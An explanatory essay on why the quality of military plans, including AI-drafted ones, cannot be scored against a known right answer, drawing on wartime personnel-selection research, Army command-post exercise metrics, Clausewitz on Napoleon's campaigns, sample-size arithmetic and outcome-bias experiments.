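# Why the quality of a military plan cannot be checked against a known right answer

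## What would it take to know that a military plan is good?

A military plan is a written account of who will do what, where, in what order and with which supplies so that a force reaches its objective. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to help draft these plans, and officials and software companies say the results are good. Nobody can check that claim by comparing a plan with a known right answer, because there isn't one.

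### What a staff does, and where language models come in

A commander's staff, the officers and specialists of a headquarters, writes the plans. Staffs exist because no commander can absorb everything that bears on a decision, as Richards and Arrington point out in *The Machine Staff* (2026). Intelligence shifts by the hour, the condition of friendly units changes, and terrain and supply limit what the units can do. So one section of the staff follows the enemy, another follows supplies, and each keeps a "running estimate", an up-to-date judgment of its own field for the commander.

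Planning follows a set procedure, called the Joint Planning Process in the United States. The staff's own thinking starts with mission analysis, where it states the problem before anyone proposes a solution. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on this step, lists what the step should produce: the tasks (including those that the order from above only implies), the limits on what the force may do, the known facts, the risks, the questions the commander still needs answered, and the mission restated in a single sentence. The staff also writes down its assumptions, which are things it does not know but has to suppose in order to keep planning, such as that a certain port will be open.

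Next the staff develops several courses of action. Each outlines one way to carry out the mission, stating which units act, where, when and for what purpose. The staff talks each one through against likely enemy responses and compares them, and the commander picks one. The staff then writes out the chosen course in full as an operation plan, with tasks for every unit, timings, resources, the plan's assumptions, and annexes on matters such as intelligence, supply and communications.

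Nearly all of this is reading and writing, so language models fit into it easily. On 31 August 2026 the US Department of Defense launched ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, on its internal platform GenAI.mil. It can be used with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, according to Oliverio (2026), in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*. Richards and Arrington expect it to serve document-heavy planning and logistics work across the department. A planner with such a tool can load an order and a stack of reports, ask for a draft mission analysis or three courses of action, and have text in the proper format within minutes. An officer then corrects it. ChatGPT Mil may not handle secret plans, but it may handle much of the drafting around them.

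Other systems are closer to use in operations. Headquarters had used NATO's Maven Smart System in exercises to follow the situation and speed up decisions, and in August 2026 NATO announced that the system was fully operational (*Strategy and AI, Part I*, Military Strategy Magazine, 2026).

The US Air Force has reported 97 percent viability for machine-made courses of action in one trial. Scale AI, which sells planning software, advertises a 36 percent cut in planning time to military commands on a sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. The claim about time can be checked if someone also measured how long planning took the old way, but it is much less clear how to check a claim that the plans are good.

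### Ground truth, and why a plan has none

Ground truth is an independently established right answer against which a judgment can be scored. To be independent, the answer must not come from the opinion of the person being judged, and preferably not from anyone's opinion.

Programming comes close to this. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, uses the example of SWE-bench, a set of real software faults that language models have to repair. Each repaired program passes or fails a set of tests. A program can pass them all and still contain a fault, but anyone can repeat the tests and get the same result. Each repair also has a price, because a company knows what it pays a programmer to do the same job.

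No label marks a single chess move as right, but the game ends in a win, a loss or a draw under rules that both players accept. Anyone who doubts the move can set up the position again and try another, a thousand times if necessary.

A staff has no set of tests to run on an operation plan before it is carried out, and no agreed final score for the result. Military success has several dimensions, as CSIS argues, and a planner has to balance risk to the force against risk to the mission while the intelligence keeps changing. If a division takes a town but loses half its engineers, whether it has won depends on what happens next and on who is judging. There is also no model answer to compare a plan with, because two competent staffs can write quite different plans for the same mission and both can be sound. Only parts of a plan, such as the fuel calculations, can be checked against a right answer.

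### Three things people mean by a good plan

It is hard to know that a plan is good partly because "good" covers three different judgments. Someone who calls a plan good may mean that it *succeeded*, in that the force reached its objective. They may mean that it was the *best bet*, the course open to the commander with the highest chance of success given what the staff knew at the time. Or they may mean that it was *sound work*, in that the staff followed the procedure, got its calculations right, stated its assumptions and produced a document that subordinate units could act on.

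An invented case shows how far these can come apart. A brigade has to cross a river by Friday, and there are two possible sites. The southern one has gentle banks and a good road. The northern one is steep and marshy. The enemy has one reserve battalion, which it can post opposite either site, and from patrol reports and photographs the staff puts the chance that the battalion is in the south at 80 percent. The staff's estimates of success look like this:

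| | Reserve is in the south | Reserve is in the north | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross in the north | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| Cross in the south | 40% | 90% | 50% |

The last column weights the other two by the staff's estimates of 80 and 20 percent. This gives 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60 for the northern crossing and 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90 = 50 for the southern one, so the commander chooses the north. The staff then writes the plan in a hurry, leaving out the traffic schedule for the approach road and never stating that the plan depends on the reserve being in the south. On the night of the attack, the reserve is in the north, and the attack fails.

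So the plan did not succeed, it was the best bet, and it was poor work. Change one circumstance and one of these verdicts can move while the others stay put. With the reserve in the south, the same badly written plan would more likely than not have got the brigade across. With another afternoon at the keyboard the staff could have turned it into a model document, and the brigade would have met the same battalion on the same bank. (The separation is a little cleaner here than in life. A missing traffic schedule can cause a jam, and a jam lowers the odds.)

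The best-bet verdict is the most fragile of the three because it depends on a probability that an intelligence officer estimated and nobody can look up. Suppose the staff had read the same photographs and put the chance of finding the reserve in the south at 60 percent instead of 80. The overall figures would then swap, to 50 percent for the northern crossing and 60 for the southern, and the commander would have chosen the worse bet. Finding the reserve in the north does not show that 80 percent was a foolish estimate, since things with a one-in-five chance do happen.

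Before giving the order, a commander most wants to know whether a plan is the best bet, meaning the one most likely to succeed. An experienced reader can judge from the written plan whether the work is sound. Success can be judged only afterwards, and only by people who agree on what counted as success. But nobody observes a plan's chance of success. People infer it from experience, models or many similar cases, and they can reach different estimates without either side having made a mistake that the other could point to.

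### The criterion that matters and the criteria at hand

Psychologists faced a similar problem during the Second World War, when the US Army Air Forces asked them to select men who would make good pilots, navigators and bombardiers. They could easily write aptitude tests, but to find out whether a test was useful, they had to compare its scores with a measure of success, which psychologists call a criterion. In *Problems and Techniques*, his report on the programme's methods, Thorndike (1947) called finding satisfactory criteria the programme's most fundamental problem and probably its most difficult. The report became the basis of his textbook, *Personnel selection; test and measurement techniques* (1949).

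Thorndike called the final goal of selection or training the "ultimate criterion". For a bombardier, it might be hitting the designated target every time in combat. People can agree on an ultimate criterion only by reasoning about what the job is for, and it usually combines several goals. A bombardier, for example, also had to fire a gun. Researchers can seldom use the ultimate criterion because it tends to be distant in time and place, mixed up with other influences, and hard to quantify. For aircrew, it was performance in combat, but psychologists reached the combat theatres only late in the war, and the records they found there were patchy and inconsistent.

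They instead used criteria that were more readily available. Thorndike called these "immediate" when they arrived early, like passing or failing primary flight training, and "intermediate" when they arrived later, like a gunnery score or a superior officer's rating. He counted the rating as intermediate even when the officer gave it in the theatre of war, because the air force ultimately cared about how well a man would perform, not how a superior would rate him.

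The same division applies to plans. The ultimate criterion for an operation plan is success in war. The criteria at hand include a simulation result, an expert's grade, a checklist score, a finding that the plan is feasible, the staff hours saved, and how long the plan lasts before someone has to change it. Each is a proxy standard, something measurable that stands in for plan quality.

The value of a proxy standard depends mainly on what Thorndike called relevance, the degree to which doing well on it takes the same knowledge and skill as the final task. He distinguished this from reliability, which is roughly whether repeated measurements agree. Low relevance is worse than low reliability because a larger sample can make up for unreliable measurements, whereas a standard with low relevance can give a clear, repeatable result about the wrong thing. His example was a vocabulary test that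 predicts grades in gunnery school well but is useless for choosing gunners who can hit targets in combat. Similarly, a panel of graders who all liked fluent prose would agree closely in judging military plans, but would consistently prefer a fluent plan to one more likely to get a brigade across a river.

The wartime figures suggest that the worry was justified. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes an experiment in which the Army Air Forces sent 1,311 applicants into pilot training regardless of their test scores. Every man in the lowest score band failed the course, compared with 23.9 percent of those in the highest, so the scores predicted training results very well. The Navy then tried to measure something closer to combat. Its psychologists asked 2,872 experienced combat pilots in the Pacific to name two men they would gladly fly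 alongside and two they would not want beside them. None of the tests devised to predict success in training predicted these combat measures "to any marked degree", and the Army Air Forces' own combat studies had similar results.

That result should be read with caution because the study could compare only pilots who had passed training and reached the Pacific, and a narrow range of ability weakens any correlation. The tests may well have kept out men who would have done badly in combat. The Navy's measure also relied on fellow pilots' opinions, so by Thorndike's reasoning even it fell short of the ultimate criterion. The figures do show that a measure can predict the next stage of a process very well while its value at the last stage remains unknown.

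Thousands of men were doing much the same job, so the psychologists could in principle follow a group of them into combat and see which of the earlier measures had predicted their performance. Testing plans this way would require a large set of comparable operations, each with a graded plan and a recorded result, but wars are too few and too unlike one another to provide it.

Even when a record of the operation exists, it can't show whether the plan was good, for four reasons. Units change a plan as they carry it out, so the result depends partly on decisions the planners never made. Chance can make a good plan fail or a bad one succeed. The enemy also makes choices, often in response to what the force is doing, so the same plan can work better against one opponent than another. And a force uses only one plan in a given situation, so nobody sees what would have happened with a different one.

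## Are plans carried out as written, and can a plan be judged by how long it lasts?

Units change a plan as they carry it out, and soldiers have long said so. Writers often quote two remarks on the subject, one Prussian and one American, usually in versions that leave out part of the meaning.

### What Moltke and Eisenhower said

The popular saying "No plan survives contact with the enemy" comes from a narrower claim by Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian General Staff in the wars against Austria and France. In his essay "On Strategy" (1871), he wrote that a plan of operations does not extend "with any certainty beyond the first contact with the main hostile force", in the English translation on the quotation site WIST. The German text, which Quotewise reproduces, is milder still, since *mit einiger Sicherheit* means something like "with reasonable certainty". Moltke reasoned that a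 battle, won or lost, changes the situation so much that nobody can see past it, and the commander then has to make new decisions.

So Moltke was setting a limit on how far ahead a staff can plan. It can plan in detail how to move and assemble an army before the first big battle, and a skirmish with an outpost need not upset any of that. The battle then puts the rest of the plan out of date whether the army wins or loses, so Moltke was not saying that plans fail.

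President Dwight Eisenhower said "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything" in a speech to the National Defense Executive Reserve Conference on 14 November 1957. The Eisenhower Library confirms the wording. According to Planet Planning's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* (2020), Eisenhower said he had heard the remark long ago in the Army, and in a 1950 letter he had credited an earlier version, about peacetime plans, to an unnamed soldier.

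Eisenhower illustrated this with a story, which Chemjobber's *Quote of the day from Ike* (2015) gives at length. Before the First World War, the Army's staff college at Leavenworth set its problems on maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. Some reformers thought it silly for Americans to practise on French ground, so the college switched to maps of places like Gettysburg. About two years later, the Army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. Eisenhower went on to say that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so the first thing to do is throw out the old plans and start again, but that people who have not been planning can't start intelligently. A column in *Joint Force Quarterly 81*, by a former military planner, similarly concludes from the story that the skill those officers gained mattered more than the plans they produced.

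A plan that nobody would carry out as written could still save a good deal of work, so "worthless" is too strong if taken literally. Buettner (1985), in *A Headquarters Effectiveness Assessment Tool (HEAT) Evaluation of Headquarters Military Airlift Command*, describes how American planners of the time arranged transport in a crisis. If an existing plan covered the situation, they loaded its list of units and transport needs and updated it. If none did, they had to build the list from scratch, which took longest and probably left more gaps.

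### How a plan changes on the way

In *On War* (1832), the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz used the word friction for the many small troubles that make simple things difficult in war, such as late messages, tired men and bad roads. Friction can arise without any clever move by the enemy. In a US division exercise in 1991, staff briefings left out supply, which caused a misunderstanding about fuel at the refuelling points that held up a whole brigade (Castro, Collingwood and colleagues, 1992, *ACCES Assessment of Command and Control During a Division-Level CPX, Late Spring*). In another exercise that summer, traffic jams on the supply routes forced a change to one plan less than an hour after it took effect (Castro, Hicks and colleagues, 1992, *ACCES Assessment of Command and Control During a Division-Level CPX, Summer 1991*).

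A staff that needs to change a plan during an operation usually issues a fragmentary order, which amends only the parts that have to change, rather than rewriting the whole order. Halpin (1996), in *The Army Command and Control Evaluation System (ACCES)*, describes a typical exercise involving many of these orders. A division has to protect the northern flank of a corps (the larger formation it belongs to) for seven days. Its commander chooses to move north fast, meet the enemy head-on and then switch to a hasty defence. Over the next three days, the headquarters issues a series of fragmentary orders that adjust schedules because of unexpected early success, shift resources, redraw the boundaries between units, tell units to withdraw and recover, and regroup them under different commanders. The corps then moves the division's rear boundary back because it can no longer support such an aggressive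 posture.

By the fifth day the division has used up about 70 percent of its resources. It is still holding and will apparently accomplish its original task. The purpose is unchanged, but the headquarters has altered nearly all of the first order's instructions for achieving it, so a claim that "the plan" produced the result needs to specify which version.

Staffs also try to write some of the changes in advance. A branch plan is an alternative prepared for something that may happen, such as the enemy's reserve turning up opposite the chosen crossing site. If that happens, the staff can skip most of the thinking and give the order. Many branch plans go unused, partly by design, because a staff that prepares one for a reserve in the north and another for a reserve in the south will need at most one of them. Others cover events that never happen. In the late-spring exercise of 1991, the division's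 original plan contained contingencies, but the division used none of them because the battle did not develop in any of the ways they anticipated. An unused plan has no result, so it can't be judged even crudely as a success or failure. Nor does going unused show that it wasn't worth preparing.

### The Schlieffen plan

Germany's attack on France in 1914 is the best-known case of a plan that changed so much that people can't agree what to blame for its failure. According to German History Docs' *Der Schlieffen-Plan (1905)*, Alfred von Schlieffen, then chief of the German General Staff, proposed in 1905 a surprise attack in a pincer movement through neutral Belgium and Holland. His successor, the elder Moltke's nephew Helmuth von Moltke, dropped the march through Holland and changed the balance of troops between the two wings. In August 1914, during the campaign, he sent two corps from the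 west to East Prussia. The army on the outer flank then turned in east of Paris instead of going around it. In September the French and British stopped the Germans on the Marne.

Officers who revered Schlieffen blamed the younger Moltke for spoiling a winning design. The historian Gerhard Ritter, who published Schlieffen's 1905 text in 1956, thought the design had been a reckless gamble from the start. Terence Zuber has argued since 1999 that it was never Germany's actual war plan, and other historians have disputed that. The lost battle they all work from can't settle the matter, because nobody ever carried out the 1905 text.

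### HEAT: judging a headquarters by whether its plans hold

Even if all plans change, the amount of change may indicate a plan's quality, because a better staff should foresee more and have to revise its plans less. The US military built two measurement systems on this idea.

The earlier one was the Headquarters Effectiveness Assessment Tool, or HEAT. Buettner explains that two defence agencies wanted to know how small a theatre headquarters could be and still survive and function during a nuclear attack. They first needed a way to tell effective headquarters from ineffective ones, so they hired Defense Systems, Inc. to devise it. Earlier evaluations had relied mostly on the evaluator's experience and impressions.

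The company treated a headquarters as an adaptive control system, such as a thermostat, which senses the temperature, compares it with a setting and acts to close the gap. A headquarters watches its surroundings, forms a view of what is going on, thinks up alternative actions, predicts their results, chooses an action and issues directions. It tries to keep casualties, losses of territory and the like within expected limits.

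The designers of HEAT decided against using combat results as the score. The headquarters they had in mind planned and coordinated but did not fight, and a force could win even if its headquarters had planned badly. They had no direct measure of the quality of a decision either, because the process of deciding was too complex. They expected good decisions to show up in the overall effectiveness of the headquarters. (Buettner also writes that no headquarters counts as effective if the mission fails. That is hard to square with leaving combat results out.)

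HEAT had 141 measures, but Buettner considers only two of them true measures of effectiveness. One was the percentage of a plan's intended period during which it was not in force. The other was the percentage of control cycles, each running from sensing to directing, in which control was excellent, adequate or inadequate. Under HEAT's theory, though, an effective headquarters could give up a plan: it recognises when the plan isn't working, develops another and puts it into effect in time.

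### ACCES: how the Army timed its plans

The Army Command and Control Evaluation System (ACCES) grew out of HEAT. The Army Research Institute's unit at Fort Leavenworth directed its development from October 1986 to the end of 1993, and teams applied it at seventeen division exercises and one corps exercise. Most were command post exercises, in which the headquarters are real and the fighting is simulated by computer.

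An application needed 16 to 20 observers. They sat in the command posts in shifts of about twelve and a half hours and wrote down what the staff knew, said and decided. One more observer sat at the simulation centre and recorded where the units actually were in the simulated battle, so that analysts could check the staff's reports. Afterwards the team examined what the officer knew when making each decision, whether that information was accurate, how long the resulting order took, and whether it matched the decision. Most scores were not ready until several days after the exercise ended.

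For this purpose a plan had four major elements: the mission, the task organisation (which units serve under which commander), the boundaries and the schedule. *Plan duration* is the time from a plan's implementation until someone changes it in substance or the unit completes it. *Plan stability* compares that with the time the staff meant the plan to last:

plan stability = actual life ÷ intended life

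A plan meant for 24 hours that lasts 12 has a stability of 50 percent. For a group of plans, the analysts divided the total hours the plans lasted by the total hours intended.

Halpin ranks what can happen to a plan, from best to worst:

1. The unit carries it out for its intended life, with no change beyond the contingencies built into it.
2. It needs minor adjustments, but the basic plan stands.
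3. The staff switches to a contingency that differs a good deal from the intended course, though the plan provided for it.
4. The staff cancels it and issues an entirely new plan.

A switch to a prepared contingency branch ranks third here, behind a minor adjustment. But in a separate measure called planning success, a plan that ends within its original contingencies counts the same as one that ran unchanged.

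### What the exercises found

Halpin reports plan durations for three exercises in 1991 and an aggregate for nine.

| Exercise | Plans scored | Median duration | Main causes of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late spring 1991 | 13 | 12.0 hours | Traffic jams that delayed the advance |
| Summer 1991, first exercise | 9 | 4.2 hours | Traffic jams; regrouping to keep up the attack |
| Summer 1991, second exercise | 20 | 4.5 hours | Regrouping after unexpectedly strong enemy reactions |
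| Nine exercises together | 106 | 4.9 hours | |

Half of the 106 plans lasted less than about five hours. Plans from the divisions' main command posts had a median life of 4.8 hours, and those from the brigades 8.5. In the first summer exercise, the staff took a median of 5.8 hours to get from noticing a problem to issuing a directive, but the resulting plans lasted a median of only 4.2 hours. These two figures come from a small sample of eight planning cycles and nine plans.

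Stability was poor too. In the late-spring exercise, the plans lasted for 113 of their 288 intended hours, or 39 percent. In the first summer exercise, they lasted for under 15 of 140 hours, about 10 percent. The executive summary of the summer assessment reports this as 10 percent of plans surviving for their intended time, but in the body of the same document none did. Both divisions scored zero on planning success, with 0 of 13 plans succeeding in one and 0 of 9 in the other.

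These zeros make the plans look worse than they were, because one major change was enough to count a whole plan as unsuccessful. In the same nine summer plans, 61 percent of the separate elements stayed in force while the plan was running, and the division changed its boundaries only twice. The median for that exercise also leaves out a tenth plan, which was still in force after 27.3 hours when the exercise ended. That plan lasted the longest, so leaving it out lowers the median. For the late-spring exercise, Castro and colleagues record two plans that lasted as long as intended but count no plan as successful, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

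Stability still matters, because even a justified change of plan at division headquarters forces thousands of people to adjust. Bornman (1993), in *Command and Control Measures of Effectiveness Handbook*, mentions an Infantry School policy that each level of command should leave half of its available time to the level below. A division with 24 hours before an attack should get its order to the brigades within 12, and the brigades then have six hours to get theirs to the battalions. If the division changes the plan four hours before the attack, the same rule leaves a battalion one hour to work out its own part. In the first summer exercise the division issued only 20 percent of its directives early enough for units to carry them out fully and on time.

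### Ways for a plan to last without being good

Vagueness helps a plan last. An order to "secure the area as the situation permits" sets no schedule, so no delay can force anyone to amend it. The stability score may not apply to such an order, because it divides a plan's actual life by its intended life, and Halpin notes that many directives leave out a start time, an end time or both. In the first summer exercise, the analysts had to drop four of the nine plans from the stability score for this reason. A staff could also raise its score by issuing orders that cover shorter periods. Six-hour orders that each last six hours score 100 percent, while a 48-hour order that lasts 24 hours scores only 50 percent, even though it gave subordinate units much longer to work with.

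How long a plan lasts also depends heavily on the enemy. In the late-spring exercise, the median plan lasted 14 hours on the first day, while the division was assembling. It lasted 3.5 and 3.0 hours on the next two days, when the division met the enemy, and plans lasted longer again once the division went on the defensive. Across the nine exercises, the median fell from 13.4 hours on the first day to 4.0 on the second, which is close to what Moltke wrote in 1871 about plans and contact with the enemy. Worse planning by the staff does not explain so large a drop in one day. Almost any plan, even a bad one, would have lasted against an enemy who did nothing. Sometimes the exercise director cut a plan short. In the first summer exercise, the director decided that the division had practised attacking for long enough and steered the scenario to put it back on the defensive.

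The measure is most unfair to a commander who drops a plan because something better has come up. Suppose the invented brigade that has to cross a river by Friday starts on a three-day plan on Tuesday evening. On Wednesday evening its scouts find an undamaged, unguarded bridge, so the commander abandons the plan and has the brigade across by midnight. The plan lasted one day out of three, so its stability is 33 percent. If the commander had ignored the bridge and fought across at the original site on Friday, its stability would have been 100 percent. In Halpin's own sketch, one of the first changes to the division's order adjusts its schedule because of unexpected early success, and the schedule is one of the four elements that count. A plan also scores high if the commander stubbornly sticks to it while it is failing, although that would count as a failure under the theory behind HEAT.

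ACCES's measure of initiative does not reliably correct for this, because a high score could come from boldness or from a mistake. The score was the percentage of directives that were either proactive, meaning that they assumed the division's own force would control events, or contingent, meaning that they provided for changes the enemy might force. The late-spring division scored 81 percent and the first summer division 75 percent, though neither had a single successful plan. A directive can assume control because the staff has misjudged the enemy, and both staffs underestimated the enemy's combat power when planning some of their attacks.

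Bornman's handbook lists a simpler measure related to plan duration, the average number of changes per order. He writes that some changes are normal in a changing situation, so the figure is useful for comparing headquarters only when other conditions are equivalent. The same condition applies to plan duration. Halpin proposed judging a new command system against a baseline of earlier exercises instead of a fixed standard. But the observers' training and the measures themselves kept changing from one version of ACCES to the next, which made a stable baseline hard to build. Even with a stable baseline, two divisions would have to face much the same enemy on much the same ground before anyone could infer much about their staffs from plans that lasted 4 hours in one division and 12 in the other.

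### The document, the staff or the concept

How long a plan stays in force depends heavily on the events around it, so duration is not a reliable measure of the plan's quality. The same plan might last two days in one battle and two hours in another.

ACCES was really meant to grade the staff, and how long a plan lasts is of some use for that if someone finds out why each plan ended. In the second summer exercise, the planners reacted to one failed plan after another by hurrying to publish the next, and they began to use only the information about their own side that was easiest to get. Some of the new plans then failed partly because that information was incomplete. The observers' notes revealed this problem, which the staff could fix, but a short median life alone could not have revealed it. A fuel shortage that nobody asked about and a traffic jam that nobody could have foreseen can both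 end a plan in an hour, but only the shortage is the staff's fault. The 1993 version of ACCES accordingly included a measure of how many changes to plans were *not* due to failures in the headquarters' own work.

That leaves the commander's basic concept, such as the choice in Halpin's sketch to move north fast and fight there instead of waiting in prepared positions. Halpin says that "neither ACCES nor any other known methodology" could evaluate it. He asks how anyone could determine whether the division's success was worth what it took to achieve, or what would have happened under a different concept. He thinks wargames might offer some clues, but a training exercise, like a real war, is too complex to repeat often enough in enough detail. In training, the commander might also pick a riskier concept than the one he thinks best, to give his staff practice. So when Halpin writes that good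 plans remain in effect throughout their intended life, "good" can't include the basic concept, because a division kept far from the enemy and from the flank it was supposed to protect could have had the most stable plan of all.

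## What does one victory or defeat say about the plan behind it?

People usually judge a commander's basic plan by whether the force won. In *On War*, Clausewitz uses four of Napoleon's campaigns to work out how much a result should count in judging the decision behind it. Napoleon defeated Austria in 1805, Russia in 1807 and Austria again in 1809, then lost most of his army in Russia in 1812.

### Napoleon's four gambles

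Clausewitz argues that all four campaigns depended on whether the enemy's ruler would make peace after Napoleon had won his battles. Emperor Francis of Austria made peace after the battles of Austerlitz in 1805 and Wagram in 1809, and Tsar Alexander of Russia did so after Friedland in 1807. In 1812 Napoleon took Moscow, but Alexander refused to make peace. Napoleon could then only turn back, which would have been a great strategic defeat even if the retreat had gone smoothly. Clausewitz therefore sets aside the disasters of the retreat, as well as any mistakes on the way to Moscow, because a more brilliant advance would still have left Napoleon needing Alexander to make peace.

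Napoleon's 1812 campaign would rank with his great successes if Alexander had given in, and the earlier campaigns would probably have ended in similar catastrophes if the two rulers had refused.

Clausewitz argues that Napoleon's failure at Moscow in 1812 does not prove he had been reckless all along and had won his earlier campaigns by luck. He calls that conclusion an arbitrary judgment, "a case only half proved", because a critic would have to trace how events led each defeated ruler to his decision, and nobody can trace them that far. He also rejects the admirers' view that the 1812 campaign deserved to succeed like the others and failed only through extraordinary bad luck. Alexander's firmness was not extraordinary, and Napoleon could have allowed for it.

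Clausewitz concludes that Napoleon judged his opponents correctly in 1805, 1807 and 1809 but wrongly in 1812, and that we know this only from the results.

Clausewitz advises anyone who praises or blames a commander to try to stand where the commander stood, collecting what he knew and leaving out what he could not know, "above all, the result". But he doubts that anyone can do this completely, because some of the commander's motives never reach the record, memoirs misreport others, and a critic can't unlearn how things turned out. He also thinks that a gifted commander may sense things about an opponent that a less gifted critic would never work out from the documents. The critic can't check such a commander's decision "like a sum in arithmetic", so ignoring the result would mean losing some evidence of whether the commander sensed correctly.

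So the critic first judges as much as reasoning allows, and only then uses the result as evidence about the rest. Reasoning can never settle everything, because commanders act on probabilities. Clausewitz wants them to leave as little to chance as the case allows, but he does not think the plan that leaves least to chance is always best, because the boldest course is sometimes the wisest.

Clausewitz's verdict on 1812 still doesn't separate misjudgment from bad luck. If Napoleon marched believing that Alexander was certain to yield, he misjudged him. If he had good reasons to put the chance at 70 percent, he may have made a sound decision and been unlucky, like the invented brigade that met the enemy's reserve in the north. Clausewitz partly concedes this when he warns that, if we judge only by the result, "right" and "wrong" should mean little more than our satisfaction or disappointment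 with it.

A critic also has to decide which results to consider, and the verdict can change with that choice. In 1797 Napoleon advanced through northern Italy against the Austrian Archduke Charles, hoping to force a battle before Charles's reinforcements arrived. Charles gave ground and left the Alpine passes open, so the advance achieved its immediate object. But the French government could know that its armies on the Rhine would not be ready for another six weeks. If the Austrians had used those weeks to move troops from the Rhine, Clausewitz writes, they could have routed Napoleon and won the whole campaign. The advance looks better again if the critic also considers the threat to Vienna, because Austria had no reserves between Charles and the capital and might have made peace to save it.

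### How far one result should move an opinion

Clausewitz gives the result some weight without saying how much, but we can calculate it in a simple case. Suppose that good plans succeed 60 percent of the time and mediocre ones 50 percent, the same odds as in the invented brigade's two river crossings. Before the battle, an observer thinks a certain plan is equally likely to be good or mediocre. If the force wins, the observer should raise the probability that the plan was good from 50 percent to about 55 percent.

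Among 200 such plans, 100 good and 100 mediocre, 60 of the good ones and 50 of the mediocre ones succeed. Since 60 of the 110 successful plans are good, a victory raises the observer's estimate that the plan was good from 50 percent to about 55 percent. A defeat would lower it to about 44 percent, because 40 of the 90 failed plans are good.

If good plans succeed 60 percent of the time and mediocre plans 50 percent, each success multiplies the odds that a staff's plans are good by 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2, and each failure multiplies them by 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Suppose a staff writes ten plans, either all good or all mediocre, with even odds at the start. If all ten succeed, the odds that the plans are good rise to 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 to 1, which is a probability of about 86 percent.

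But even a staff whose plans succeed 60 percent of the time would achieve ten successes out of ten in only about one of every 165 sets of ten operations. Its most likely record is six successes and four failures, which gives odds of 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or about 1.22 to 1. That puts the observer at 55 percent, the same as after one victory. At these rates, Napoleon's three successes would have raised the observer's estimate to 63 percent by 1809, and the failure in 1812 would have lowered it to 58. That drop is far too small to justify calling the three earlier campaigns reckless instead of brilliant.

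The result also depends on the observer's initial estimate. If the observer had thought that only one staff in ten was good, ten straight successes would raise the chance that this staff is good to about 41 percent.

All of this assumes that the observer already knows the two success rates. In practice someone would have to discover them. Suppose an army wants to know whether plans drafted with a language model succeed more often than plans drafted without one, and suppose the true rates are 60 and 50 percent. By the usual convention, it wants no more than a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference where there is none (a two-sided test, since the difference could go either way), and an 80 percent chance of detecting the real one. The standard approximation is:

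trials of each kind ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. The middle bracket measures how much results vary by luck, and the divisor is the square of the gap between the rates. A slightly fuller version of the formula gives 388, so the army would need about 390 operations of each kind, or 780 in total. Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a true difference of 55 against 50 percent would take about four times as many.

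The same problem arises with a simple bet. In a conversation published by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2022), Jules van Binsbergen says that after a single bet at odds of 55 to 45, it is nearly impossible to tell whether the person who made it was mistaken, but that over a hundred such decisions the results gradually start to reflect the odds. Even then, someone who decided by tossing a coin would get 55 or more right about 18 percent of the time.

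### Why wars do not supply the trials

These calculations need trials that are independent (one result does not affect the next) and comparable (each plan faces much the same task), and wars are neither.

Napoleon's earlier campaigns changed the odds of his later ones. According to Clausewitz, he counted on the fear he inspired. In 1797 that fear was fresh, but by 1812 long struggles had weakened it and his enemies had learned that they could hold out. Within a single campaign, a first victory can instead make later ones more likely, by leaving the enemy so short of men and guns that the next nine come easily. An observer who counted these as ten independent successes would be 86 percent sure that the plans were good. If the last nine simply followed from the first, the right figure would be close to 55 percent.

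Staffs' success rates are not comparable because armies tend to give their best staffs the hardest jobs. A staff that succeeds in half of its very hard operations may be better than one that succeeds in 60 percent of its easy ones. Counting more operations only measures this misleading difference more precisely. Exercises can control the task better, but they accumulate slowly. The nine US Army exercises yielded only 106 timed plans.

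### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision as better or worse because of its outcome, even when the outcome should not count. The standard demonstration is *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), which reports five experiments in which participants judged decisions after learning how they had turned out.

An outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the decision-maker knew things the judge does not. A patient's death, for example, may mean that the surgeon saw a warning sign and ignored it. Baron and Hershey ruled this out by giving participants all the relevant information the decision-maker had, including the probabilities.

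In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Each student rated both versions, spaced well apart. Across all the matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should affect the ratings. One was unsure and seven said no, although outcomes had affected the ratings those seven gave.

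In medical cases, it can be unclear what the physician really knew, so the third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 for certain or gamble on an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The outcome of the option he turned down also affected their ratings. When he took the certain $200, they rated his decision at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

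In the fifth experiment, the bias favoured the worse decision-maker. Each of 111 students read about a fellow student who chose between two decks of cards, with a red card winning $20 for both of them. One deck was half red, and the proportion of red cards in the other was unknown. In one version, the fellow student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is less than half red, but not after a red one. So the student who switched after losing had decided better than the one who switched after winning. After the wins, 13 participants became more willing to let this person choose for them and 1 became less willing. After the losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

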